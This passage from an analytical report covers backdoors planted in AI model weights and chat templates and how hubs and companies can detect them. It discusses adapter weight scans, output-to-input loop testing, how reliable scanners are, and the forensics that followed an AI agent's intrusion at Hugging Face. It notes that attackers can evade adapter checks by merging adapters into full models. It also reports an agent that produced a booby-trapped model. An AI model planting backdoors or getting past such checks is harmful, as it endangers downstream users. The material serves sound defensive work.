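| Frontier developer | Plant the backdoor in a copy of its own model and see whether its checks find it. | Review recent changes to weights and training data, and who made them. | Hold releases that the technique could affect until the records have passed an independent check. Tell customers what it found. |

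Template-level backdoors are at the late stage, and weight-level backdoors are at the early stage. A frontier developer could reasonably move to the middle column sooner than a company would, because one missed backdoor would reach many of the developer's customers.

Early responses can take very little effort. In *The Program You Never Read*, Elliott (2026) describes building a scanner for chat templates on 24 October, a month before Düzgün's report. He didn't need an incident to see that these templates were programs people ran without reading.

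To check weights, a hub could start with adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reduces an adapter to one number based on the size of its changes to 196 parts of a model. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, and the hub doesn't have to know the trigger or run the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also screens adapters without running them, by looking for changes concentrated in a few directions. But an attacker can evade a check on adapter files by merging the adapter into the full model and uploading the merged model instead.

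At the middle stage, a company could try the method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, which repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions. Limiting each chain of answers to four steps reduced queries by 60%, still caught every backdoored model that longer chains had caught, and raised no false alarms. The company must be able to recognise a malicious answer, so the method suits backdoors with an obvious payload better than those that produce slightly insecure code.

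Early and middle responses should also have an end date, since otherwise the team would have a permanent task for every old paper. If a year passes with no further sign, the team can go back to the previous column.

### What would count against adoption

Wide, repeated scans that find nothing could strengthen the sceptics' case, provided the detectors are good. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models would miss two of them only 1% of the time, so if it scans a whole hub and finds nothing, the hub is unlikely to contain even two. With a detector that catches only 10%, a hub could contain 28 backdoored models and the scan would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Repeating the scan with the same detector doesn't help much, since it will tend to miss the same models again.

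Current detectors fall well short of this. Tanveer's scanner rated every clean model suspicious and gave the same rating to one of five backdoored models. A model hub that used it would see models flagged even if none had backdoors.

Even scanners for ordinary malicious code are unreliable. *SafePickle* (2026) tested four existing tools on 727 files from Hugging Face. The tools scored between 7% and 63% on F1, a measure that combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper's own method scored 90%, though on a dataset its researchers had assembled.

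Attackers' choices could provide better evidence. They still use many methods that are easier than AI backdoors. In April, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) reported that one attacker was using Hugging Face to distribute malware and store stolen data. In December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described pages that lead people looking for game cheats to a program that steals their data.

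These cases show that easy methods still work, which both sides already accept. A more useful test is what attackers do after a defence improves. PyTorch provides one small example, since its recent versions block by default a common way of hiding code in model files. The ARTEX agent's first fake model used that method, but it also contained code that runs if the user gives permission, so its operator had another easy method and did not need to alter the weights.

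Defenders would have a stronger test if hubs checked every template, popular software stopped running bundled code, and agents resisted most prompt injections. If attackers then spent a year or two turning to stolen accounts and fake downloads rather than altered weights, defenders would have good reason to lower their estimate of the risk from altered weights. If attackers started altering weights, the people who expected them to adapt would have been right.

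### Making the signs visible

Public incident records include only attacks that someone noticed. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, gives an AI-written summary of findings that Google had already published. CNCF's *nullifAI* records the two broken models of January 2025 in a catalogue of attacks on software supply chains. MITRE has added more than 20 case studies to ATLAS and produced its first Rapid Response Report, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as a faster way to analyse new incidents. People who find a suspicious model that hasn't yet caused an incident can contact Microsoft's AI Red Team at an address given in Microsoft (2026).

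Sharing samples lets a second laboratory check the first one's work. According to HiddenLayer, Hugging Face sent VirusTotal the files from repositories connected with the July agent intrusion, and researchers with a subscription can still get them there. Hubs could also exchange the fingerprints of malicious files automatically, instead of relying on someone like KIberblick to spot a copy on another site. If the backdoor is in a model's weights, they would also need to keep the whole model, because a fingerprint finds exact copies but not compressed or retrained ones.

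Scanning is already frequent. Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner whenever someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. The security company Protect AI had scanned four million models there by 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*, and Cisco inspects new models as they arrive. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a scan every few hours for code that runs when a model loads. However often it runs, a scanner that looks only for code will miss a backdoor in a model's weights.

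After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and found no evidence of tampering with other models on the hub, according to Elastic, a security software company. The safety restrictions on commercial AI models hindered the forensic work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The investigators used an open model, GLM 5.2, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Before an attack happens, other companies should choose a model that will analyse malicious material.

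After a serious agent incident, a company should save the exact model file, its template, the settings and the full log before reinstalling anything. Comparing the model with a fingerprint stored where the intruder couldn't reach it would then show whether someone had changed the file. Even if the fingerprint matches, the model may already have had a backdoor when the company downloaded it, so investigators would still need to replay the session on the original developer's version.
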